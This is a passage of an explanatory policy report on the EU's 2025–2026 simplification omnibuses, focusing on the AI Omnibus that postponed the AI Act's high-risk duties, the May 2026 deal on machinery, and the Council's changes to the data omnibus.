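| VI | Chemicals, cosmetics, fertilisers | 8 July 2025 | Labelling delay adopted November 2025; provisional deal on the rest, June 2026 |
| VII | AI and data | 19 November 2025 | AI Omnibus in force since 27 July 2026; Council position on the data omnibus, 21 October 2026 |
| VIII | Environment | 10 December 2025 | Council position on part of it, June 2026 |
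| IX | Cars and vans | 16 December 2025 | Council still working on its position |
| X | Food and feed safety, pesticides, biocides | 16 December 2025 | Biocides change adopted May 2026; Council position on part of the rest |
| – | Taxation | 24 June 2026 | Agreement due by end of 2027 |
| – | Energy products | 24 June 2026 | Agreement due by end of 2027 |
| – | Citizens | Planned for late 2026 | – |

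After EU leaders met in March 2026, Parliament, the Council and the Commission agreed on the "One Europe, One Market" roadmap. The roadmap set a deadline of June 2026 for the AI Omnibus and the end of the year for all the other omnibuses proposed in 2025 (Council of the EU, 2026).

In February 2026 the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, judged in *Tracking progress in the EU's simplification effort* (2026) that progress in practice was limited because most measures were still under negotiation. Several deals followed that spring. The think tank also complained that the EU had done little about the incentives that make its laws complicated, and no omnibus addresses those incentives.

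Parliament and the Council have not accepted everything the Commission proposed. In April 2026 the Council stopped work on two proposals in the environmental package that governments disliked. The proposals would have suspended rules on who represents foreign producers in national waste schemes. A draft Council position on limits for pesticide residues failed to win enough support in June.

### The same tools in every field

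EU officials call a measure horizontal when it cuts across policy areas. The simplification drive is horizontal because the Commission applies a few standard tools to laws that otherwise have little in common.

The quickest way to simplify is to postpone a deadline, which Brussels calls "stopping the clock". The EU did this for sustainability reporting in April 2025, seven weeks after the proposal. It then gave companies two more years, until August 2027, to start checking their battery supply chains for abuses, and moved new labelling rules for chemicals to January 2028. In each case the Commission put the delay in a separate bill, and Parliament and the Council passed it well before they agreed on changes to the rules themselves. The battery delay took eight weeks, while the rest of the same package took more than a year to reach a provisional deal.

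A second tool is to exempt companies or shorten their reports. Under the first omnibus, the EU's sustainability reporting law covers only companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. Importers of no more than 50 tonnes of covered goods a year are exempt from the carbon border levy. The simplification drive also extends relief for SMEs to small mid-caps, though the fourth package limits that group to companies with up to 1,000 staff and the AI Omnibus to those with up to 750.

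The Council organised its own work in the same way, setting up a group of diplomats dedicated to simplification. The group has dealt with batteries, environmental permits, small electric cars and personal data.

Simplification proposals covered digital law before it had an omnibus of its own. According to *Simplifying EU digital laws for competitiveness*, which Marcelin (2025) wrote for Parliament's research service, the fourth package would exempt small mid-caps, under certain conditions, from the GDPR's requirement to keep records of data processing.

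These tools, such as later deadlines and shorter forms, help when a law is too burdensome or its deadline arrives before companies can prepare. They do much less about the differences between member states, the problem for which Draghi had the best evidence, because they do not make 27 national authorities interpret a rule in the same way.

### How much of Draghi's list the EU has carried out

Simplification is only a small part of what Draghi recommended, and the EU has been slow to act on his report as a whole. The best-known count comes from the European Policy Innovation Council (EPIC), a think tank that divides the report into 383 recommendations and compares each with the laws the EU has adopted. EPIC first found that the EU had implemented about 11 per cent of the recommendations. The finding caused a stir, and Nestoras (2025) defended it against charges of pessimism in *The 11% that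 shook Brussels*.

*Två år efter Draghirapporten* (Colliander, 2026) puts the share of recommendations the EU has carried out in full at 11.2 per cent in September 2025, 15.1 per cent in January 2026 and 15.7 per cent in July. The number rose from 43 to about 60 over that period, with only about two added in the first half of 2026. Including recommendations carried out in part brings the July share to 41.3 per cent.

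Other organisations report higher implementation rates. *Implementing the Draghi Report*, by the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne, tracked 567 recommendations up to May 2026. It found an implementation rate of 30 per cent, with more than half of the recommendations in formal negotiations. Vasques (2026), in *EU falls short on Draghi reform agenda, new report shows*, reported that the Joint European Disruptive Initiative, which promotes high-risk research, put the rate at 26 per cent in September 2026. None of the 30 policies the initiative considers most important was complete.

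The results differ partly because the report does not number its recommendations, so each organisation has to decide where one ends and the next begins. Each also has to decide how much credit to give a half-finished law. None of the three finds that more than a third of the recommendations have been fully implemented. A simple count also gives a change to a reporting form the same weight as joint EU borrowing, so it is a poor guide to the effect on growth. Xinhua's *Europe's drive for competitiveness gets tougher two years after Draghi report* (2026) noted that defence and energy were competing for the money that Draghi's investment plans would need. Omnibus bills cost the EU budget very little, which helps to explain why governments agree on them sooner.

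### The digital package of November 2025

The case for a digital omnibus rested on overlap. A company that makes a connected device with AI in it may have to follow the GDPR, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products. Marcelin points out that each has its own deadlines, reporting procedures and enforcers. The Commission asked for evidence on 16 September 2025 and published its package two months later, on 19 November. It had five parts:

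- **The AI Omnibus**, which amends the AI Act.
- **The data omnibus**, a bill to amend the GDPR and other laws on data and cybersecurity.
- **The Data Union Strategy**, a policy paper on giving AI developers more and better data. It promises "data labs" where companies and researchers can work with varied data sets, support for synthetic data where real data are scarce, and a legal helpdesk for the Data Act, the law on who may use the data that connected products generate.
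- **European business wallets**, a bill to give companies one digital identity that they can use with authorities across the EU.
- **A digital fitness check**, a review of the whole digital rulebook, which began with a public consultation.

According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *European business wallets*, a company could use a business wallet to sign and seal documents, prove that it holds a licence, and delegate authority to a representative. The Council has adopted its negotiating position on the bill. The bill is one of the few parts of the package aimed directly at fragmentation, because a company expanding abroad currently has to prove its identity under 27 national systems.

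The European Commission's *Digital Package* estimates that the wallets would save up to €150 billion a year if every company used one. That is hard to believe unless most of the savings fall outside the administrative costs covered by the Commission's burden target, because the target implies that those costs total the same amount. The Commission predicts that the changes to data, AI and cybersecurity law together will bring one-off savings of up to €5 billion by 2029.

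The fitness check comes closest to the sector-by-sector test that Draghi wanted. It is meant to examine how digital laws work in combination, which is hard to do in a bill that amends them one article at a time. But the Commission opened the consultation on the same day it proposed two bills to amend the most important of those laws, so the review can inform only later bills.

### What the data omnibus would change

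The most disputed proposal concerns the definition of personal data. Companies often pseudonymise data by replacing names with codes and keeping the key separately. Suppose a hospital sends coded patient records to a software company that has no access to the key. Under the Commission's proposal, the records would remain personal data for the hospital but not for the company, provided the company had no means of identifying the patients. The GDPR would then not restrict what the company did with the records. The Commission would also gain the power to issue detailed rules on pseudonymisation as technology changes.

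The Commission says the proposed change to the definition of personal data only writes a recent judgment of the EU's Court of Justice into law. The EU's data protection authorities disagree. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who supervises how EU institutions handle data, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, 2026, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Member states sided with the authorities. They kept the existing definition and added rules on pseudonymisation, with guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together.

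The Commission wants to confirm that developers may use personal data to train AI on the ground of "legitimate interest". The GDPR already allows companies to process personal data without consent on this ground if their interest outweighs the interests of the people concerned. The proposal would give people an unconditional right to object. The Council broadly accepts the idea, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, calls the legal basis shaky.

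The Commission proposed a larger change for cookies, the small files that websites store on a user's device. Users could refuse all of them with one click, and a website would have to respect that choice for at least six months. Eventually, people could set their preferences once, in the browser, for every site. Harmless uses, such as counting visitors, would need no consent. The rules would move from the ePrivacy Directive, an older law, into the GDPR, with fines of up to 4 per cent of turnover. The Commission estimated that businesses would save more than €800 million a year.

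In June 2026, 13 member states wanted to remove cookies from the bill, as Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reported. The Council's final position keeps the cookie rules in the ePrivacy Directive and rejects the central browser setting. It also lengthens the list of uses that need no consent and bars websites from repeating a consent request within four months. Germany and France had warned that the Commission's version could harm European business. Some cookie banners would still disappear, but Rudl notes that tracking would become easier in some cases.

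The proposal on incident reporting is simpler. A bank hit by a cyberattack may currently have to report it to different authorities under several laws while its staff are still trying to stop the attack. The Commission wants a single EU portal, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, that would pass one report on to every authority entitled to it. The Commission expects this to halve the reporting work for a large majority of organisations. Several governments objected that the system would be complex and that holding so much sensitive information in one portal could be a security risk. The Council prefers a national portal in each member state.

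The bill would also merge data laws so that, according to the Commission, companies would deal with two main ones, the Data Act and the GDPR, instead of five. The bill would end compulsory registration for data intermediaries, companies that help others share data. It would let public authorities demand data from businesses only in emergencies, which the Commission expects to save companies about €20 million a year. Some cloud providers would be exempt from duties to make it easier for customers to switch, if their contracts predate those duties. The Commission estimates that this exemption would save a one-off €1.5 billion.

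Bruegel's distinction between efficiency and distribution helps to sort these proposals. The single reporting portal would mostly improve efficiency, while a narrower definition of personal data would save companies work but give individuals less control over their data. Robin Berjon, a specialist in digital policy, makes a similar division in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (2026) and finds that only a few of the data provisions are genuine simplifications. But the Council weakened proposals of both kinds by keeping the existing definition of personal data and rejecting the EU portal, which would have helped address the national differences that Draghi complained of.

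### Where the data omnibus stands

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Cyprus, which chaired Council meetings in the first half of the year, had planned for this to happen nearly four months earlier. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against. Trilogues cannot start until Parliament also has a position, which Rudl reports should happen in February 2027, so the roadmap's end-of-2026 deadline cannot be met.

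Parliament first has to settle a large number of amendments. The privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 on the GDPR and ePrivacy rules alone for its *Ranking* (2026) of members. In March, the digital rights network EDRi welcomed a Council draft in which member states had dropped the new definition and a proposal to weaken safeguards against automated decisions, though *The Digital Omnibus* warned that other risks remained. In June, Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for data protection, complained that member states had weakened the GDPR reform, according to Agence Europe's *Michael McGrath criticises EU's lack of ambition on simplification*.

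### Why the AI part went first

The Commission had put its changes to the AI Act in a separate bill from the start, as it had done with the delays for batteries and chemicals. It did so because the Annex III duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and a postponement that came after that date would have been of little use. EU leaders therefore set an earlier target for the AI deal than for the other omnibuses.

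The data omnibus had no such deadline. If it fails or is delayed, companies continue to follow the GDPR, as they have since 2018. It also affects rights that people already use and systems that national governments already run, whereas the AI Omnibus mainly postpones duties that do not yet apply. The Council took less than four months to agree its position on AI and eleven months to agree one on data. If the two had been combined in a single bill, the dispute over cookies alone could have delayed the AI Act's new dates until the old ones had passed.

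## Why was the AI Act reopened, and how was the deal reached?

The AI Act had been in force for fifteen months when the Commission proposed to amend it on 19 November 2025, and companies did not yet have to meet its requirements for high-risk AI systems. By then, Draghi, the heads of large European companies and the US government had all pressed the EU to loosen its technology rules. The EU was also behind in preparing the standards and setting up the authorities that companies needed to comply.

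### Draghi asks for a pause

Draghi returned to Brussels on 16 September 2025 to review progress in the year since his report. Most of his speech, published as *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), was about investment, energy, industrial policy and joint borrowing. He discussed the AI Act in a few sentences, after complaining that the GDPR raises the cost of data.

Draghi wanted the EU to pause the AI Act's next stage, the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as critical infrastructure and health, "until we better understand the drawbacks". He did not object to the rules that already applied. The bans had "landed without major complications", he said, and codes of practice and Commission guidelines had clarified AI developers' responsibilities.

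This went further than his report, where he had asked for simpler rules and regular reviews. He did not say what the drawbacks might be or how large. A pause is also a poor way to discover them, since companies that don't have to comply produce little evidence about the cost of complying. Trials with a few volunteer companies could provide some evidence, but he did not propose them.

Draghi also wanted authorities to judge AI models once they are on the market, by what they can do in practice and the risks they have demonstrably caused. The high-risk rules instead require a provider to show that its system complies before selling it. The AI Omnibus postpones that check but does not replace it with the kind of enforcement Draghi wanted.

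Draghi's speech cannot have started the process, because the Commission had been collecting complaints since April and opened its call for evidence on the digital package the same day he spoke. Kroet and Genovese reported in *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, was already promising a digital omnibus that would cover AI. At most, Draghi strengthened the case for adding a delay to a bill the Commission was already planning.

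### What the companies wanted

In July 2025, two months before Draghi asked for a delay, the chief executives of more than 40 European companies wrote to von der Leyen to request a "two-year clock-stop" on the AI Act. According to Kroet and Genovese, the signatories included the heads of the chip-equipment maker ASML, the industrial groups Siemens and Philips, and the French AI developer Mistral.

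The chief executives said they wanted the two years to prepare for the rules and to allow "further simplification" of them. They got less time than they asked for, with a pause of 16 months for Annex III systems, such as hiring software, and 12 months for AI in regulated products.

That same month, more than 50 organisations, including the digital rights group Access Now and the European consumer organisation BEUC, warned the Commission against reopening or delaying the Act. They argued that nobody had produced credible evidence that deregulation was necessary or would work.

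The Commission did little to answer them. It received 718 responses to three consultations in the spring and summer and 513 to its call for evidence in the autumn, and 106 small companies answered a separate survey. It reported broad support for applying the rules more simply, but more disagreement about particular measures. Beyond that, it relied mainly on internal analysis. It estimated that the changes would save between €297 million and €433 million, but did not carry out an impact assessment, the study it normally uses to compare the effects of different options.

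In its proposal, the Commission justifies this by calling the amendments technical and saying there were no options worth comparing. That is hard to accept, because Parliament and the Council later replaced the Commission's method of setting the new dates and then argued for weeks about which products the Act should cover. Both decisions involved options with different effects on companies and on the people the Act protects.

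### Late standards and missing authorities

The best-documented reason for reopening the AI Act is that the EU was not ready to apply it. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to produce harmonised standards by April 2025. In November 2025, nine months before the Annex III duties were due to begin, the Commission reported that the standards and much of its own guidance were still missing.

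National governments were late too. Kroet and Genovese found that in September 2025 it was still unclear in most member states which authority would supervise companies. The Commission also reported delays in approving the outside bodies that must assess some high-risk systems.

These delays cost companies money even before a rule applies. Without a standard, the maker of a hiring tool must decide for itself how much bias testing is enough. It may then have to repeat the work when the standard appears, or if an authority set up later disagrees. A company whose product needs an outside assessment is worse off, because it cannot lawfully sell the product until an approved body is available to assess it.

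Experts were still drafting the standards in the spring of 2026. When Parliament and the Council signed the AI Omnibus in July, they still cited the "delayed availability" of standards as a reason for the new dates. The Omnibus calls for the Commission to have the necessary support in place "in due time" but sets no date for the standards. The Commission must now also request further standards for companies that have to comply with both the AI Act and a product-safety law, which adds to the work.

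Some of the Commission's guidance will arrive late in the new timetable. Its guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law are due by 1 August 2027, and its guidance on monitoring systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027. The Annex III duties will begin three months later, on 2 December 2027, even if the standards are unfinished.

Late standards are a good reason to postpone the high-risk duties, which supporters of strict and loose rules could equally accept. The other changes were not needed because of late standards but came out of the simplification drive. They gave small mid-caps the relief designed for SMEs and softened a staff-training duty that had applied to companies since February 2025.

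### Pressure from Washington

The US government has publicly pressed the EU over its technology rules in general. In the summer of 2025 President Trump threatened "substantial additional tariffs" on countries whose laws target American technology companies. The Commission replied that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate its own market.

There is much less evidence that Washington influenced the changes to the AI Act. On 7 November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the Commission planned to pause parts of the Act under intense pressure from big technology companies and the Trump administration. A senior EU official told the newspaper that the EU had been "engaging" with the administration on adjustments to the Act, according to Reuters' *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act* (2025), but Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The Commission confirmed only that "a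 reflection" on delays was "still ongoing", according to Anadolu Agency's *EU considers delay to landmark AI Act amid US, industry pressure* (2025).

Several news outlets repeated the story, but their accounts all go back to the *Financial Times*, so they do not count as separate evidence. Nolan (2025) explained in *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act* that the newspaper had seen a draft of the proposal. Its report of the plan was correct, as the Commission proposed a delay twelve days later, but that does not establish the motive. Semafor's *EU mulls AI Act pullback to catch up in AI race* (2025) included European technology groups among those the newspaper said had pressed for the change.

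The US made its most explicit offer on 24 November, five days after the proposal. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in Brussels that Washington would agree to "a cool steel and aluminum deal" if the EU rolled back its technology rules, as Bloomberg's *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025) reported. The US was charging 50 per cent tariffs on both metals. Euronews (2025) reported a milder version, in which Lutnick wanted the EU to apply its rules in a "more balanced" way and did not ask it to remove them.

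Teresa Ribera, a Commission vice-president, answered the same day that the digital rulebook was "not up for negotiation", according to Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). But Virkkunen had met Lutnick earlier that day and described the digital omnibus to him, PYMNTS reported, citing the Commission's account of the meeting. Describing the bill did not amount to bargaining over it, but the Commission evidently thought the Americans would be glad to hear of it. If it hoped for lower tariffs in return, it did not get them at first. In mid-December American officials were still refusing to cut tariffs unless the EU eased its rules.

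The content of the deal also counts against the idea that Washington dictated it. The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, which also apply to European makers of software, medical devices and industrial equipment, but not the rules for general-purpose models, which most directly affect the large American developers. US pressure may have helped, since American companies also benefit from the delay, but the letter from European companies and the missing standards are enough to explain the delay without it.

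### The reasons in the press releases and the reasons in the law

The EU institutions publicly presented the AI Omnibus as a competitiveness measure. When the Council agreed its position in March 2026, Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot minister who spoke for the Council, said governments wanted to "build a more competitive Europe". The Council's press release, *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence*, names Draghi's report in its background section. It also quotes the November 2024 Budapest declaration, in which EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution".

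Recitals 2 and 40 of the law attribute the delay to late standards and the late establishment of authorities. Recital 40 adds that keeping the original date would have risked a significant rise in costs. Recital 21 mentions competitiveness, but only to support the request for standards that cover the AI Act and product-safety law together, not to justify the delay.

Some of the difference arises because recitals and press releases have different purposes. The AI Omnibus has the same legal basis as the AI Act, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules for the single market. The Omnibus's recitals have to fit that legal basis and withstand a possible court challenge. A press release is meant to persuade voters and businesses that the law is worth having.

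Recitals and press releases are therefore not reliable guides to motive. Draghi could have had influence without being named in the recitals. The Council's press release does mention him, but that proves little, because the passage describes the origin of the whole simplification drive and would fit any of the omnibus bills.

Draghi's influence is clearest in what the bill covers. Late standards alone would have justified a short law that changed a few dates, like the one that delayed checks on battery supply chains. The Commission also added relief for mid-sized companies, changes to supervision and less paperwork, all part of the agenda it had built on his report. The effect of his request for a pause is much harder to trace. The chief executives had already made a similar request, the standards were late regardless, and the official reasons for the delay differ from his.

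### The opening positions

The Commission first proposed that the high-risk duties would start once it confirmed that standards and other tools were available, with 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the latest dates. This fit the official reason for the delay, but companies could not have planned for a date that depended on a future Commission decision. Parliament and the Council both preferred to make the two latest dates the fixed start dates.

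The Council of the EU agreed its position on 13 March 2026, less than four months after the Commission's proposal. It said member states "shared the sense of urgency". They kept most of what the Commission had suggested. Two parliamentary committees voted the following week, and the full Parliament adopted its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. That was a much wider margin than the final text received in June.

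| Issue | Commission, November 2025 | Council, 13 March 2026 | Parliament, 26 March 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | When standards and tools are ready, with latest dates | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Same as Council | Same as Council |
| AI in products that have their own safety law | Stays under the AI Act | Stays under the AI Act, with guidance to reduce the burden | Lighter duties under the AI Act | Machinery leaves most of the AI Act; the Commission can limit duplicate duties for other products |
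| Use of sensitive personal data to find bias | Easier, with safeguards | Only where strictly necessary | Only where strictly necessary | Only where strictly necessary |
| AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | No new ban | Ban | Ban | Ban |

Around the turn of the year, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, caused a scandal because people could use it to undress others in photographs. In response, Parliament and the Council each added a ban on such systems to the bill. Governments made a late exception to let police generate synthetic abuse material when they infiltrate paedophile networks, according to MLex's *Common position on AI Act changes endorsed by EU countries* (2026).

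Parliament and the Council were therefore close on most of the bill, including the dates. They disagreed about products.

### The talks fail over products

The centre-right majority in Parliament wanted to free medical devices, toys, machinery and other products from having to satisfy the AI Act on top of their own safety laws. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party and one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, later said Parliament had wanted this for twelve sectors.

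Germany sided with Parliament. According to Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, Chancellor Friedrich Merz told German chief executives in April 2026 that he would try to exempt industrial AI from what he called a regulatory "straightjacket". This is the clearest case of a national government pressing for a particular change. Merz spoke five months after the proposal, so his remarks help explain the content of the deal but not why the Commission reopened the Act.

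Most governments and the Commission did not want to go so far. CADE's *EU legislators fail to agree on delay to AI Act* attributes the resistance to several member states and to other political groups in Parliament, which feared gaps in the rules. Parliament's other lead negotiator, Michael McNamara of Ireland, accepted that overlapping rules cause difficulties, but warned that moving AI into product laws could turn out "deregulatory rather than simplifying". More than 40 civil society organisations also wrote to Parliament in mid-April to oppose the changes.

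Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European work on AI standards, also raised a practical objection. He asked legislators not to change the structure of the high-risk rules, because this "would invalidate some of the foundations" of several years' work (quoted by Casovan in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*). If he had been right, the law could have delayed the standards further, although the EU justified it on the grounds that they were already late.

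The negotiators had planned to finish at their session on 28 April, but ended it without a deal after 12 hours. A Cypriot official, speaking for the Council's presidency, said the Council had been unable to reach an agreement with Parliament. Parliament accused the Council of being unwilling to compromise. Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026) reports that the two sides also disagreed on the details of a ban on sexual deepfakes, although both wanted one.

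### How the August deadline shaped the bargaining

The failure put at risk a delay that all three institutions supported. Negotiators had to agree well before 2 August to leave time for the formal votes and publication. The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026) predicted that the old date would stand unless they reached an agreement before June.

The Commission had put the delay and the disputed changes into one bill, which it had not done for batteries or chemicals. Parliament and the Council therefore could not adopt the new dates without settling the argument about products, or at least agreeing to drop it.

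Yet AI in products was less urgent, because the duties covering it were not due to take effect until August 2027, a year after those for companies selling hiring software.

That probably weakened the members of Parliament who wanted the exemptions. If they held out and the talks collapsed, the businesses that most wanted relief would have had to comply with the Annex III duties within weeks, without standards. Governments that opposed the exemptions also wanted the delay, but a collapse would at least have left the Act as they had originally agreed it. No negotiator has said publicly that they reasoned this way, but the outcome fits, since Parliament obtained an exemption for one sector out of twelve.

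### The agreement of 7 May

The two sides met again on 6 May and negotiated for nine hours, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). They were still discussing industrial AI in the early morning. Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that they came out with a deal at 4.39 a.m.

The agreement depended on moving machinery out of most of the AI Act. For the other products, the Commission can lift particular duties in the AI Act where a product law already gives equal or better protection. The Council of the EU describes these decisions as implementing acts, but the signed law makes them delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block.

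Kokalari said she was "disappointed that Member States did not share our ambitions". *Parliament and the Council reach agreement on the amendment* (Dell'Omodarme, 2026) describes the result as a partial victory for Germany. That is fair, since Merz had wanted to free industrial AI in general. The governments that resisted kept medical devices, toys and lifts within the Act, but had to accept that the Commission may later lighten the duties on these products.

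The Commission had wanted to give providers of AI systems already on the market six more months to start marking the text, images and sound those systems generate. Parliament wanted the extra time to end on 2 November 2026, and the negotiators settled on 2 December. Dell'Omodarme's further claim that the Council accepted the rest of Parliament's simplification measures in full is therefore not quite right.

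The negotiators rejected or scaled back several of the Commission's proposals, including its flexible start date. The Commission had wanted to abolish the registration of systems that fall within a high-risk area but qualify for an exemption, but the Council restored that duty in March and it stayed in the final text. The Commission had also proposed to transfer the duty to train staff in AI from companies to itself and the member states, but companies kept a softer version of it. The law firm Linklaters concluded that modest simplifications had become more modest still, while Reuters called the AI Act itself "watered-down". Both descriptions are accurate, because the negotiators weakened the Act less than the Commission had proposed in some places and more in others.

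The August deadline forced negotiators to settle the dates, but they postponed much of the argument about products. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which of the AI Act's duties it will limit for which products, and manufacturers who failed to win an exemption in May can now press it for broad limits.

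## What does the deal change for companies of every size?

The AI Omnibus gives smaller companies some extra relief, but most of its changes apply equally to companies of every size. They affect when the high-risk duties begin, which products must meet them and how much paperwork companies have to do. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), negotiators had settled nearly all of these changes by May, and later edits before the law was signed were mainly technical.

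### Later dates for high-risk systems

The deal postpones the duties for Annex III systems, such as hiring software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postpones those for Annex I systems, such as AI in medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The delay covers the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of everyone who supplies or uses them. A supermarket chain that uses a tool to rank job applicants therefore gets the same extra time as the company that makes the tool.

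The Commission's November 2025 proposal used these dates only as a fallback. The Annex III duties would have begun six months after the Commission decided that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available, and the Annex I duties twelve months after that decision.

If the Commission had made its decision on 1 March 2027, the maker of a hiring tool would have had to comply from 1 September 2027, and the maker of an AI-equipped medical device from 1 March 2028.

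The trigger's advantage was that people would have got the Act's protection as soon as companies could reasonably provide it. But companies might have had only six months' notice, and the Commission would have decided for itself what was adequate. It could have relied on harmonised standards, on common specifications (technical rules that it can adopt itself) or on its own guidelines. It could therefore have started the countdown without the standards whose absence had justified the delay.

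In recital 40, Parliament and the Council justify the new dates by saying they give companies the time they need to adapt, but they do not mention the trigger. The most likely reason for dropping it is still that companies can plan for a fixed date. By making the fallback dates the start dates, Parliament and the Council also gave companies the longest delay the Commission's proposal allowed.

### Systems already on the market

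The original Act exempted high-risk systems that reached the market before 2 August 2026, unless their design later changed significantly. The Commission proposed replacing that date with the day the high-risk duties begin, and Parliament and the Council agreed. The cut-off is now 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

The exemption applies to a type and model of system, not to each copy. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that if one unit lawfully reached the market before the date, the company can keep selling the same model without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. The law sets no end date for those sales.

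This turns part of the delay into a permanent exemption. Under the original Act, a hiring tool first sold in early 2027 would have had to comply from the first day, but now it may never have to.

The threshold for qualifying is low. Under the Act, a company places a system on the market when it first supplies the system for use in the EU as part of its business, even free of charge, so supplying one customer in November 2027 would be enough. The term "unit" also fits a hospital scanner better than an online service, where every customer uses the same running copy.

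Three limits apply:

- The Act's bans cover old systems as well as new ones.
- If a system is meant for use by public authorities, its provider and the authorities that use it must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes.
- A significant change in design ends the exemption, and the provider must then meet all the high-risk requirements, including the conformity assessment.

The Omnibus does not define a "significant change". A recital in the original Act treats it as equivalent to a "substantial modification". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, defines that term as a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. This test is awkward to apply to an exempt system because its provider may never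 have carried out a conformity assessment.

Fixing a typo in the interface clearly doesn't count as a significant change, and replacing the underlying model probably does. Retraining the same model every few months on new job applications is harder to classify. The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modifications, which could matter as much to software companies as the new dates.

### Marking AI-generated content

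The Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that other software can detect. This duty began on 2 August 2026 for systems launched on or after that date. The Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, two months earlier than the Commission had proposed.

Old generative systems got four extra months to start marking their output, but that grace period has now ended. A provider that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Unchanged high-risk systems, by contrast, can stay exempt indefinitely.

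The extra time applied only to machine-readable marking. The Act's core transparency duties still began on 2 August for every system they cover, regardless of when it first went on sale (Stephenson Harwood, *The "Digital Omnibus" on AI*, 2026). These duties also bind companies that only use AI. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* that deployers as well as providers would have to label artificial content that looks real.

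Some large developers began to explain their methods soon afterwards. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that by late August Anthropic had explained how it would mark text from its model Claude. Uuk adds that experts rejected claims that such marks make AI writing worse.

### What counts as a safety component

AI built into a regulated product can be high-risk only if it is a safety component. The original definition covered any component with a "safety function" but left that term undefined. The Commission's proposal kept this definition, but Parliament and the Council narrowed it.

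A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI that serves only the non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control does not count. The one exception is AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, which is always a safety component.

In a building with several lifts, for example, AI that chooses which lift to send to reduce waiting times is there for efficiency, so it falls outside the definition of a safety component. AI that keeps the doors open when it detects a person between them is a safety component. AI that adjusts the motor to save electricity has no safety purpose, but it is still a safety component if a fault in it could make the lift drop too fast.

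The provider decides what a system's intended purpose is, so without the exception a manufacturer could avoid the high-risk duties by calling a feature a convenience in its manual. But the exception refers only to health and safety, while the general definition also mentions property. A convenience feature that could damage a building but not hurt anyone therefore seems to fall outside the high-risk tier.

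On the whole, this clarifies the old rule more than it relaxes it. Few authorities would have treated AI as a safety component if it had no safety purpose and its failure posed no danger. Manufacturers still benefit from the explicit wording, because a cautious legal department might otherwise have classed every AI feature in a lift as high-risk.

Under a related change, a third-party assessment no longer makes the AI inside a product high-risk if the product needs that assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with radio signals.

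### Machinery moves to its own law

Parliament and the Council moved machinery to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, alongside civil aviation. The Commission had planned only to publish guidelines on how the Act and the EU's machinery law fit together.

Manufacturers will still have to meet requirements for AI. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028, the same day as the AI Act's duties for other products. They have to reflect the AI Act's rules on:

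- risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security;
- quality management and the keeping of logs;
- monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

Until standards exist under the machinery law, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. They will therefore meet similar requirements under one law instead of two, and will save by following a single set of procedures.

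The list leaves out the AI Act's duties for deployers. The Act will not require a factory that uses an AI-controlled press to assign competent people to oversee it, though workplace safety law still applies.

The larger risk is delay. Parliament and the Council chose the date to avoid a gap in the law, but they provided no fallback. If the Commission missed the date, neither law would contain the full set of requirements for AI in machines. Either institution can block the Commission's text within two months, or four if it asks for more time. Still, the two institutions gave the Commission stricter instructions for machinery than for aviation, where it only has to take the AI Act's requirements "into account" when it writes detailed rules.

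### The power to switch off overlapping duties

Makers of medical devices, toys, lifts and other products must still follow both the AI Act and the safety law for their product. The original Act already let them combine some of the work, for example by covering AI risks in an existing risk management system. The deal goes further by letting the Commission limit particular AI Act duties for these products, a power the Commission had not proposed.

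The Commission's power covers most of the requirements for high-risk systems and most of the duties of the companies that make and supply them, but not the duties of deployers. A hospital that uses an AI diagnostic device would keep its own obligations even if the Commission relieved the manufacturer of some.

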